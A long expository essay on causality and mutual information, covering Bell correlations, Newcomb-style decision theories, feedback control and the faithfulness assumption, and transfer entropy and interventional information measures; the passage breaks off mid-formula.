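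Conditioning on a common effect can create dependence even when the records are complete. When every toss of the two coins is recorded, I(A;O) = 0. If the analyst then conditions on whether either coin showed heads, the conditional mutual information is 0.19 bits, because this repeats the clerk's selection inside the calculation.

Selection can affect careful studies too. In the larger Facebook study, Gordon and colleagues kept only outcomes with at least 5,000 responses in the test group, and they acknowledge that among campaigns of equal size this favours ads that worked. This selection may have raised their median lifts, but it does not explain why the adjusted estimates exceeded the trial results, since both came from the same campaigns.

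### Correlations between distant particles

Measurements on entangled particles produce a dependence that fits none of these patterns. A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. In each laboratory, an experimenter chooses one of three detector settings and gets the answer yes or no. With suitable particles and settings, the answers always agree when the two settings are the same. Each answer on its own is equally likely to be yes or no, so with equal settings the two answers have 1 bit of mutual information.

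An ordinary common cause could explain that much, if both particles left the source with the same list of three answers. But at least two of any three yes/no answers are the same, so at least one of the three possible pairs of settings must give matching answers. If the experimenters picked two different settings at random, their answers would match at least one-third of the time. Quantum theory predicts one-quarter, and experiments agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* concludes that no theory that explains such correlations by the state of the particles at their common source can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, so recording more about the source would not fully explain the correlations.

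Nobody can use these correlations to send a message. An experimenter chooses the setting but cannot control the answer, and the distant laboratory gets yes half the time whatever the setting is. The mutual information between the setting and the distant answer is therefore zero, and the setting does not influence that answer in the sense used here.

Conditioning on the near answer can again make the near setting appear to influence the distant answer. Suppose the distant laboratory keeps one setting, and the near experimenter tosses a coin to choose between that setting and a different one. The two answers match with probability 1 if the settings are the same and ¼ if they differ. Given the near answer, the near setting and the distant answer share about 0.55 bits of mutual information. But the people in the distant laboratory can learn the near answer only through an ordinary message.

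Some physicists still look for hidden causes behind the correlations, such as influences that travel faster than light, causes that act backwards in time, or a hidden link between the particles and the experimenters' choices of setting. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, show that all of these explanations violate faithfulness, at least when the causal graph has no cycles. The hidden influences would have to balance exactly, so that no one could use them to send a signal. The de Broglie–Bohm theory, for example, is deterministic and has causes that act faster than light. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell’s Theorem*, observe that if agents in such a world cannot use these causes to send signals, there must be a limit to what they can learn about the world's underlying physical state.

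## Actions that match a prediction or a copy

People agree that visiting a doctor does not cause the infection. They disagree much more about what an agent should do when somebody has predicted its action, or when a copy of it is making the same choice elsewhere. The action then carries a lot of information about the prediction or the copy's choice, which it cannot physically affect, and some philosophers think the agent should choose as if it could.

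### Three problems and their information

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

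Suppose an observer thinks the agent equally likely to take one box or two. The contents then match the action 99 times in 100, and the two share 1 − H(0.99) ≈ 0.92 bits. But the graph is

action ← disposition → prediction → contents,

where the disposition is whatever about the agent the predictor studied. If somebody seized the agent's hand after the predictor had left, the box would be full with probability ½ whichever way the hand moved. By the definition used so far, the action does not influence the contents.

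The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. For an observer who thinks either choice equally likely, their actions have one bit of mutual information, but forcing one agent to defect would not change what the other does. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the other agent's choice in place of the opaque box.

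The smoking lesion is a variant of the smoking gene. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then 89% of smokers and 11% of non-smokers get cancer, and the mutual information between smoking and cancer is about 0.51 bits. If exactly the people with the lesion smoked, it would be 0.92 bits, and the table of probabilities would be the same as in Newcomb's problem.

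### Acting on the news or on the effects

Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed and Arif Ahmed defends, tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory, whose early versions include those of Allan Gibbard and William Harper and of Lewis, tells it to choose the action with the best effects. If C is the state that the action cannot affect, such as the contents of the box, and U(a,c) is the payoff, the two values of an action are

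evidential value = Σ P(c|a) U(a,c),

causal value = Σ P(c) U(a,c).

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the only difference is whether the agent's belief about C shifts with the action it is considering. If I(A;C) = 0, the two values are equal, so the theories agree.

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the evidential value of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. In causal decision theory, the opaque box is full with some probability p whatever the agent does now, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every p.

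A very small dependence between the action and the contents is enough to make the theories disagree. With these payoffs, the evidential theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At that threshold, the mutual information between the action and the contents is less than a millionth of a bit. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this kind are therefore fairly common. Employers predict whether their staff will be trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend, and both are usually right more than half the time. A predictor of an AI system might be able to read its source code.

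The main argument for the causal theory is dominance. The money is either in the box or not, and either way an agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Gibbard and Harper also argued that the problems must be decided the same way. Avoiding a harmless pleasure because only sick people enjoy it looks clearly irrational, and turning down $1,000 because only rich people turn it down looks like the same mistake. Causal theorists accept that agents who take both boxes usually end up poor. They reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, an answer Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce.

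The evidential theorist replies that an action that is more likely in some states than in others is evidence about which state obtains, regardless of what causes what, and that it would be odd for an agent to ignore evidence just because the agent produced it. The evidential theorist also points out that in Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box get the million more often than people who take both boxes.

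*Causal Decision Theory is false*, a paper by Ahmed, makes the same point with a case that has no predictor. An agent must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the past state of the world caused the agent to take Bet 2. Nobody can affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if the past determines what people do, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

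The causal theory reaches its answer by comparing outcomes that include taking Bet 1 when the past has caused Bet 2, which never happens in a deterministic world. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends the causal theory against a related dilemma by treating the laws of nature as a kind of predictor and letting the causal ranking of options shift with the agent's beliefs about its own choice. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's problem favours the causal theory and Ahmed's cases favour the evidential one, so neither theory is adequate as it stands.

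Philosophers also disagree about how to state the causal theory. Gibbard and Harper used the probabilities of counterfactuals, statements such as "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000". *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (Dorst, 2013) objects that such statements do not always match the causal relations that matter to the choice.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should take one box and also smoke, although Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results if it occurred everywhere that procedure is run or modelled.

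Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines a different sum has to imagine both displays changing. If both calculators are also pink, imagining one green leaves the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an accurate prediction is related to an action in the same way that the two displays are related to each other. The lesion, by contrast, does not model anyone's reasoning, so its connection with smoking is a mere correlation.

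In the graph, the theory replaces the disposition with the output of the decision function:

action ← output of the function → prediction → contents.

Under the causal theory we intervene on the action, while under the functional theory we intervene one step earlier, on the output. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 if we set the output to "one box" and 0.01 if we set it to "two boxes". If both settings are equally likely, the output and the box's contents have 0.92 bits of mutual information, which measures the effect of intervening on the output.

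| Problem | Information shared | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 0.92 bits | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Exact copy | 1 bit | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | 0.51 bits | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |

Binding contracts give a reason to treat the predictor and the lesion differently. An agent that follows causal decision theory will sign a contract, before the prediction, that forces it to take one box, because signing makes the million much more likely, but it will refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing does nothing for its health. Mutual information cannot distinguish the two problems, since they can have the same table of probabilities. They differ because changing how the agent decides before the prediction changes the contents of the box but does not affect the lesion.

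A causal theorist can accept all of this. Both sides agree that the disposition influences the contents and that the later movement of the hand does not. They disagree about what the agent is choosing when it stands in front of the boxes. The causal theorist holds that the agent is choosing only the movement, because the disposition has already had its effect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, however the agent reaches that choice, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

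Their theory has a serious gap because it relies on asking what would follow if a function gave a different output for the same input, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for answering such questions. Logic fixes the output for a given input, so the question is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. There are established methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but none for the graphs this theory needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

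### Two programs that print the same digits

According to Reichenbach's principle, every dependence comes from influence or a common cause. In a web forum exchange about whether a shared computation produces any correlation at all, a reader proposed a counterexample: two instances of one program, on opposite sides of the universe, produce the same output with no causal contact.

Jonathan Richens, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that if the program is deterministic, its output has probability 1. Two outputs that are each certain are independent, since 1 × 1 = 1, so there is no correlation to explain. The reader then suggested a program that prints the binary digits of π. Someone who doesn't know a particular digit gives 0 and 1 a probability of ½ each on both machines, but is sure that the machines agree. Under those probabilities, the two outputs have 1 bit of mutual information.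 Richens objected that a statistical correlation requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, which successive digits of π are not. If both programs instead print the same string of coin tosses, the correlation is real, but it has an ordinary common cause, because somebody had to toss the coin and send the results to both machines. The reader pointed out that the same string could arise twice by accident. Richens answered that the probability of this approaches zero as the string gets longer.

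Tom Everitt, who helped extend the decision theories to sequences, agreed with Richens about the statistics. The digits are random only to someone who has not calculated them. Everitt thought that such a correlation might have a common logical cause, but that nobody yet knew how to make the idea precise. The reader was willing to say that all statistical correlations come from causes, provided "statistical" is used in this narrower sense.

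Each answer is correct for the probabilities it uses. If the two programs compute the same digit a thousand times, their outputs never vary, so the mutual information is zero. If both programs are given the same randomly chosen position in each trial, their outputs vary across trials but always agree, and the mutual information is about 1 bit. The position is then a common cause in the usual sense, and the dependence disappears among trials with the same position. The position does not explain why both programs compute the same function. Copying usually explains that, though Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens who discover arithmetic separately and whose calculators still agree.

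Another way to compare the cases is to use algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues mention it as a basis for inferring causal relations where nobody can intervene. Two identical printouts of a million coin tosses share about a million bits, which only a common source would plausibly explain, but two printouts of a million digits of π share little more information than a short program for printing them, which two people could easily write independently.

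### Knowing one's own inclination

Evidential theorists can also argue for smoking, using Ellery Eells's "tickle" defence. The lesion has to affect behaviour somehow, presumably by producing a craving that the agent can feel. The defence is that the agent should take this craving into account before treating its action as evidence. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, then among people with the same craving, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, so I(A;O|craving) = 0. Vassend (2022) observes in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that this amounts to conditioning on a variable that blocks the path from the common cause. This is the same remedy as recording the sign, except that here the agent itself is the observer.

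The defence has limits. A lesion might also influence the decision in ways the agent cannot feel, in which case some dependence remains. A good enough predictor might foresee a change of mind that can't be inferred from the agent's present inclination. And if everyone with the craving smokes, they can't be compared with abstainers who have it.

An agent's beliefs about itself can raise the same difficulty. If it is certain that it will take both boxes, it cannot calculate the probability of a full box given that it takes only one, because it would be conditioning on an event of probability zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action some probability. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when the tickle defence works, it makes an evidential agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who wants the million cannot use it.

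Vassend describes a different kind of case, with no common cause to condition on. A computer works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers and has no repair shop nearby. The owner should leave the computer alone, because doing so will not change how well it works and tinkering will probably make it worse.

Vassend argues that both premises of this simple inference cannot hold in the evidential theory. The overall probability that the computer works is an average of its probabilities given each action, weighted by how likely each action is. If every other action gives a probability below this average, leaving the computer alone must give one above it. Suppose the computer works with probability 0.9 if left alone and 0.5 if its owner tinkers, and the owner thinks there is a 20% chance of tinkering. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 ×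 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving the computer alone therefore raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, although it does nothing to the computer. In the causal theory, the owner can instead compare each intervention with 0.9, the probability that the undisturbed computer works.

The argument needs the owner to give tinkering some probability. An owner who is certain to leave the machine alone has an average of exactly 0.9 and can hold both beliefs. The evidential theory also still recommends the right action, since 0.9 is more than 0.5, but Vassend objects to the reasoning. One reply is to give up the premise that leaving the machine alone makes no difference to its probability of working. Vassend objects that the owner's expectations about the computer would then depend on expectations about the owner's own behaviour, and could not simply match how often it has frozen before. But if nobody tinkered in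 the past, an evidentialist can use that record to estimate how the computer behaves when left alone.

The owner's action and the state of the computer share about 0.10 bits of mutual information, which correctly indicates that the choice between tinkering with the computer and leaving it alone matters. But mutual information, like the evidential theory, does not distinguish doing nothing from other actions.

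### Several decisions in a row

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the evidential theory for an agent that makes a series of choices. The agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or it can treat its whole plan as evidence. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent may pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Illness has a value of −10, seeing the doctor −4 and petting a kitten +1. The agent that considers its whole plan notices that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The agent that considers only its next action learns nothing about the parasite until a kitten appears, so it pays for the test.

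The causal theory does not split in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the later actions gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone, because an intervention is not evidence about what came before. Causal theorists may still differ, since *Subjective Causality* (2024) predicts that people who reason with causal graphs will be consistent over a series of interventions, while those who reason with Lewis's possible worlds will behave differently.

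A causal agent would pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, but only if it could sign before the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, it could then expect $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, against $11,000 without the contract. Signing after the prediction would only lose it money. Evidential agents never need the contract, since they would take one box anyway.

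Evidential agents have a reason to avoid looking inside the opaque box. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, its action provides no further information about them, so the mutual information falls from 0.92 bits to zero and the agent takes both boxes. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. A causal agent has no such reason to avoid looking, because it takes both boxes either way.

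In a problem from Derek Parfit, the agent cannot avoid learning the outcome before it acts. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies 99% of the time. Once in the city, causal and evidential agents would both keep the money because the rescue is already certain. They know this in advance, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays even though it is already safe, because the driver's decision depended on what the agent's decision procedure would do in the city.

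## Influence without dependence

A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by running the heater hard on cold days and hardly at all on mild ones. The heater's output therefore has almost no relation to the room's temperature, even though the temperature would rise and fall with the weather without the heater.

### A thermostat in numbers

Let D be the disturbance, the number of degrees by which weather, open doors and visitors would move the room from its set temperature if the heater stayed at its average output. Its variance is 1. The action A is the heat the thermostat adds or withholds, measured by its effect in degrees. The thermostat offsets the disturbance except for a small error e, which is independent of D and has a variance of 0.01. The outcome O is how far the room ends up from the set temperature:

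A = −D + e,

O = D + A = e.

If D and e follow bell curves, the mutual information between two of these quantities is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. For the action and the temperature, ρ² ≈ 0.0099, so

I(A;O) ≈ 0.007 bits.

Now disconnect the thermostat and draw the heater's output at random, with the same variance as before. The temperature then has a variance of 2.01, of which 1 remains once the action is known:

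I(A;O) = ½ log₂(2.01/1) ≈ 0.50 bits.

That is 70 times as much, with the same heater in the same room. Under the working thermostat, the action and the disturbance share ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits of mutual information, even though the heater does not affect the weather.

Better control makes both figures more misleading. With an error variance of s, the action shares ½ log₂(1 + s) bits with the temperature and ½ log₂(1 + 1/s) bits with the disturbance. At s = 0.0001, these are 0.00007 and 6.6 bits.

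Real thermostats sense the room's temperature, not the weather, and respond to its distance from the set value. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind facing a disturbance that varied much more slowly than the controller responded. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance but only 0.002 with the variable it controlled. The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable was 0.043, and in these runs correlations smaller in magnitude than about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero. So the disturbance affected the output only through a variable that had no measurable correlation with either.

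Kennaway found that recording the disturbance helps only if the record is almost complete. The output and the disturbance together determine the controlled variable exactly, so their sum has a correlation of 1 with it when the whole disturbance is measured. When the observer could measure only 90% of the disturbance's variation, the correlation fell to 0.13, because the controlled variable varied much less than the unmeasured part of the disturbance.

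### Actions that hardly vary

The mutual information between an action and an outcome cannot exceed the action's entropy. If a town chlorinates its water every day, that action has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the number of people who fall ill is also zero, no matter how many would fall ill without the chlorine. The mutual information is zero for the same reason when an agent has found the best action and always takes it.

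Rare actions can have a large influence on outcomes while having almost no mutual information with them. If an operator shuts down a plant on one day in a thousand, the daily decision has an entropy of 0.011 bits. Its mutual information with any outcome can't exceed that, even if every shutdown prevents an explosion.

Janzing and colleagues consider this reasonable if the aim is to measure how much the variation that actually occurs contributes to the outcome. They also note that the effects of rare actions are hard to estimate from sparse data. But the town council wants to know what would happen if it stopped chlorinating, and a value of zero doesn't help answer that question.

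### Effects that reverse

Many staircases have one lamp and a switch at each end, and flipping either switch always changes the lamp. Let A be the position of the bottom switch and O the state of the lamp. Suppose the top switch can't be seen from the bottom and is equally likely to be up or down. The lamp is on when the two positions differ (exclusive-or), so it is on half the time whichever way the bottom switch points, and I(A;O) = 0. For someone who can see the top switch, I(A;O|top switch) = 1 bit, provided the bottom switch is also up half the time.

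The bottom switch, like the bet on a fair coin, has no influence in the probabilistic sense used so far. Janzing and colleagues still want a measure of causal strength to count such cases as influence, because the switch does affect the lamp when the other switch is fixed in either position.

The masking is complete only if the hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down. If it is up 60% of the time, the bottom switch and the lamp share 0.03 bits. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that such near-independence is common in systems that cycle through phases, because an effect can be positive in one phase and negative in another. Its predator-prey example is odd, since fewer predators seem to help the prey in both phases, but the general point stands. The paper says that no delicate tuning is necessary, but the positive and negative effects must still roughly balance over the whole cycle.

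Opposite effects can also reach the outcome by different routes. In a case that Germund Hesslow published in 1976, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots). Pregnancy raises it too, and the pills prevent pregnancy:

pills → thrombosis,

pills → pregnancy → thrombosis.

In an invented example, 40% of women not on the pill become pregnant in a given year, and none of those on it do. The risk of thrombosis is 1 in 1,000 for a woman who is neither pregnant nor on the pill. Pregnancy adds 5 in 1,000 and the pill adds 2. Without the pill, the average risk is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 in 1,000. With it, the risk is 1 + 2 = 3 in 1,000. The mutual information between taking the pill and thrombosis is therefore zero, yet the pill triples the risk for a woman who would not have become pregnant anyway. The effects cancel only at this pregnancy rate. If only 10% of the women would otherwise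 become pregnant, the pill would double the average risk.

Hesslow used the case against Patrick Suppes's probabilistic theory of causation. *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978) replied that the theory did not have the problems Hesslow saw in it.

An action can influence an outcome without any dependence between them, even when no effects cancel, if the outcome can come about in another way. *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger, 2017) retells a story in which a dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb and the terrorist sets off the bomb with the left hand instead. The bite changes how the bomb goes off but not whether it does.

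### The faithfulness assumption

A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent, either unconditionally or once other variables are known. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines faithfulness as the requirement that the graph imply every independence in the data's distribution. Kennaway summarizes faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". The staircase and the pills violate it, and so does the thermostat, because D and O are independent even though D has two routes to O.

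Programs that reconstruct causal graphs from data usually rely on faithfulness, since they drop the arrow between any two variables that look independent. Given data on the pills, such a program would detect that pills and thrombosis are independent and that each is related to pregnancy. It would then output the graph that fits this pattern, pills → pregnancy ← thrombosis, in which blood clots affect whether women become pregnant.

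*Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) shows that part of the faithfulness assumption is testable. In the staircase example, an observer who records both switches and the lamp finds that every pair is independent but the three together are not. No graph is faithful to that pattern, so the observer can tell that the assumption fails. In the pill example, a false graph fits the data perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the failure from the data.

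The usual defence of faithfulness comes from Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Suppose an action affects the outcome directly with strength a, and also affects an intermediate variable with strength b, which affects the outcome with strength c. In a linear system, the two routes cancel only if a = −bc. If a, b and c are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that this equation holds exactly is zero. Weinberger compares it to hitting a line on a dartboard with an infinitely thin dart. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995) proves a similar result for discrete variables, such as those with yes or no values.

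The mathematics is sound, but natural systems aren't always random draws. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that a randomly chosen real number has zero probability of being a fraction, yet people meet fractions all the time. Living things that fail to balance their internal conditions tend to die, so the ones left to study are the balanced ones. Some sea slugs live in estuaries where the water's saltiness changes greatly with the tides and seasons. They can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells work together to keep the salt balance steady. Andersen argues that the slugs' internal saltiness is independent of the water's across the range of conditions in which they normally live, although the water affects their cells in several ways.

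Designers also aim for balance, an objection Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover raised about policymakers. In Daniel Steel's example, a city improves its roads, expects people to drive faster, and hires just enough police to stop deaths from rising. Steel thinks that aiming for this balance does not guarantee it. The city can count on it if it can control the number of deaths and nothing else keeps pushing that number off target, but those conditions may not hold.

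Weinberger replies that deliberate balance always involves a variable the graph leaves out. In the city example, it is the decision about how many police to hire, which depends on how dangerous speeding is. In the animal example, it is survival, so biologists are studying cases selected by their results. If the graph includes the missing variable and the data include cities that hired no police, roads and deaths are related again. This is a good answer for a researcher who can find such cities, but it does little for an observer whose records all come from places that hired police.

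Even in systems nobody designed, a dependence can be too weak to detect. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated thousands of random linear systems with effect sizes spread evenly between −1 and 1. When the systems had ten variables, each directly connected to two others on average, about 90% contained at least one correlation that was within 0.01 of zero even though the graph did not require it to be zero. About 70% contained one within 0.001 of zero.

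Near-zero correlations are less common than those percentages suggest if only one action and one outcome matter. Uhler and colleagues counted correlations between every pair of variables given every possible set of the others, or 11,520 combinations in a ten-variable system. For a single action with one direct and one indirect route to the outcome, and effect sizes distributed in the same way, the chance of a correlation below 0.01 is about 1%. But the chance of one below 0.1 is about 11%, and a correlation of 0.1 is as weak as the one between the thermostat's action and the temperature.

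How much a missing dependence counts against influence depends on how often influence produces a dependence. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, 10% of actions influenced the outcome, and a dependence appeared for 90% of those actions and 5% of the others. Finding no dependence then lowers the probability of influence from 10% to about 1%. But if the agent is a regulator, and its influence produces a dependence only 10% of the time, the same finding is very weak evidence, lowering the probability only from 10% to 9.5%.

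### What randomising the action repairs

Randomising helps when the agent's policy hides the influence. It does not help when the hiding happens somewhere between the action and the outcome.

| Case | As observed | Action randomised | Further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.007 bits | 0.50 bits | None needed |
| Chlorine every day | 0 | Above 0 | None needed |
| Staircase switch | 0 | 0 | Record the top switch: 1 bit |
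| Contraceptive pills | 0 | 0 | Prevent pregnancy in both groups: 0.0004 bits |

(The last figure assumes that half the women take the pill. It is tiny because thrombosis is rare, even though the pill triples the risk.)

Full randomisation can be disruptive. In the thermostat example, it raises the typical deviation of the room temperature from 0.1 to 1.4 degrees, and randomising the chlorine would be unacceptable. A less disruptive method is to leave the thermostat running, add a small random amount of heat with a variance of 0.01, and record the amount. The mutual information between the added heat and the temperature is then 0.5 bits, and the typical deviation rises only to 0.14 degrees. The observer has to read the temperature before the thermostat corrects for the added heat.

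A control system outside the agent may also counteract the agent's action. Kennaway describes a candle burning next to a room's thermostat. The candle warms the air around the thermostat only briefly, because the furnace cuts back, and the rest of the room gets colder. Tossing a coin to decide when to light the candle would not restore the missing dependence near the thermostat, but it could still be informative. If an action should change a variable for a known physical reason and the variable stays the same, a control system is probably at work, and the next step is to look for whatever changes to compensate.

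When two routes cancel, the experimenter has to block one of them to see the effect. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) gives the example of a gene that affects another gene's activity both directly and through a third gene that compensates. Switching off the first gene doesn't change the second gene's activity unless the experimenter has already switched off the compensating gene. The equivalent for the pills is a trial in which every woman uses another reliable contraceptive and is randomly assigned to take the pill or not. Comparing women who happened not to become pregnant is a weaker substitute, because factors such as age could affect both pregnancy and thrombosis.

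Mazaheri and colleagues turn this into a general procedure that intervenes on several variables at once. In simulations with cancelling routes among ten variables, it recovered most of the graph, while two standard methods made 15 to 19 errors in graphs of about 25 arrows. The procedure assumes no hidden common causes and requires experimenters to fix many variables simultaneously, which is sometimes possible with genes but rarely with people.

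Slow measurement can hide an influence even when the action varies at random. The current through a capacitor is proportional to how fast the voltage across it changes. Kennaway simulated a voltage that wandered smoothly and at random, and sampled it at long intervals. The voltage and current readings had no detectable mutual information, although the voltage completely determined the current. The current depended on small changes in voltage from one moment to the next, and the samples were too far apart to capture them. Andersen warns of the same problem in living systems. If a process recovers its balance in 50 milliseconds, readings taken every 500 milliseconds will show no disturbance.

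Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, is less worried by such cases. Regulation by feedback is widespread, and the standard defences of faithfulness do not cover it, because the system corrects itself over time rather than producing two effects that cancel along separate routes. But a model can be right for one time scale and wrong for another. Opening a window cools a room for several minutes, until the heater restores the temperature. A minute-by-minute graph of the room therefore needs an arrow from the window to the temperature, but a graph of its daily averages may not need one.

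## Measures that use interventions instead of observed frequencies

Observed frequencies can hide an influence or suggest one that does not exist, so several researchers have built measures, still in bits, from the probabilities that interventions would give. By all of these measures, the shutters do not influence the rain. For the room, the measures give values from −0.5 to 0.5 bits under the forecast policy, where I(A;D) = 0, because each compares the agent's actions with a different baseline.

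Two older measures for time series of actions and outcomes use only observed frequencies. Later researchers brought in interventions because of these measures' failures.

### Predicting the next outcome

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber proposed in 2000, is the amount by which the past of one series helps to predict the next value of another, for someone who already knows the second series' own past:

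T(A→O) = I(past A; Oₜ | past O).

Anyone with a long enough record can estimate it. Conditioning on the past of O removes some misleading dependence. For example, two series that follow the same daily cycle are correlated, but if the cycle is regular, each is already predictable from its own past.

The same conditioning can also remove real influence. In an example from Ay and Polani, two machines each display 0 or 1, and at every step each copies what the other has just displayed. They start with different values, so they swap them forever:

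(0,1) → (1,0) → (0,1) → …

Each display alternates, so its last value predicts its next value with certainty. The other machine's past therefore can't reduce the uncertainty any further, and the transfer entropy is 0. Yet setting the first machine to 1 would make the second display 1 at the next step, whatever it would have displayed otherwise.

If the machines instead ignore each other and each reverses its own value at every step, the displays go through the same sequence. The transfer entropy is again 0, this time correctly. No formula applied to the displays could distinguish the two cases.

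For that reason Janzing and colleagues call the example somewhat unfair to transfer entropy, and they analyse a version in which it has a better chance. Each copy now goes wrong with a small probability ε, so the record does contain evidence of which machine copies which. Predicting a machine from its own past means going back two steps, through two copies, and the prediction fails if exactly one of them went wrong. Predicting it from the other machine involves only one copy. With H(p) for the entropy of a biased coin, as before,

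transfer entropy = H(2ε(1−ε)) − H(ε),

whereas the mutual information between a machine's value and the copy of it is 1 − H(ε). No common cause contributes to that second figure if one looks at a single copying step on its own.

| Copies that go wrong | Transfer entropy | Information passed by one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.99 bits |

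The more faithfully the machines copy each other, the closer transfer entropy gets to zero.

Transfer entropy can also be positive when there is no causal influence. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin every hour, and one screen shows the result immediately while another shows it an hour later. The first screen's past predicts the second screen perfectly, so the transfer entropy from the first to the second is 1 bit, but tampering with the first screen would not change the second.

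Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback, adds up similar terms over a whole series and includes the current action:

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁,…,Oₜ₋₁).

It also conditions on the whole past of O, so for the two perfect copying machines every term after the first is zero.

*Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) relates directed information to interventions. For one action and one outcome, the directed information from A to O is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(a|o) and P(a|do(o)). It compares what one should believe about the action after seeing the outcome with what one should believe after setting the outcome. If O does not influence A, setting O gives no information about A, and the divergence equals the whole of I(A;O). If O influences A and nothing else connects them, the two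 distributions are the same and the divergence is zero. Directed information therefore discounts influence that runs from the outcome to the action.

Directed information gives the correct result under the forecast policy. The rain moves the shutters, so the directed information from shutters to rain is 0, although I(A;R) = 1 bit. But if the agent watches the clouds, which also bring the rain, directed information is 1 bit in both directions. Raginsky shows that this happens for any pair of variables linked only by a common cause.

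Swapping A and O in the comparison gives the distance between P(o|a) and P(o|do(a)), the quantity that Geiger and colleagues bounded. If this distance is zero, an observer can learn the effects of the action without an experiment. Raginsky also gives a conditional version, which shows when a recorded variable S that the action does not affect is enough to correct for confounding. Averaging P(o|a,s) over the ordinary frequencies of S gives P(o|do(a)) if and only if the conditional distance is zero.

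### Setting the action

Ay and Polani's information flow keeps the formula for mutual information but replaces seeing with setting:

I(A→O) = Σ P(a) Σ P(o|do(a)) log₂ [ P(o|do(a)) / P\*(o) ],

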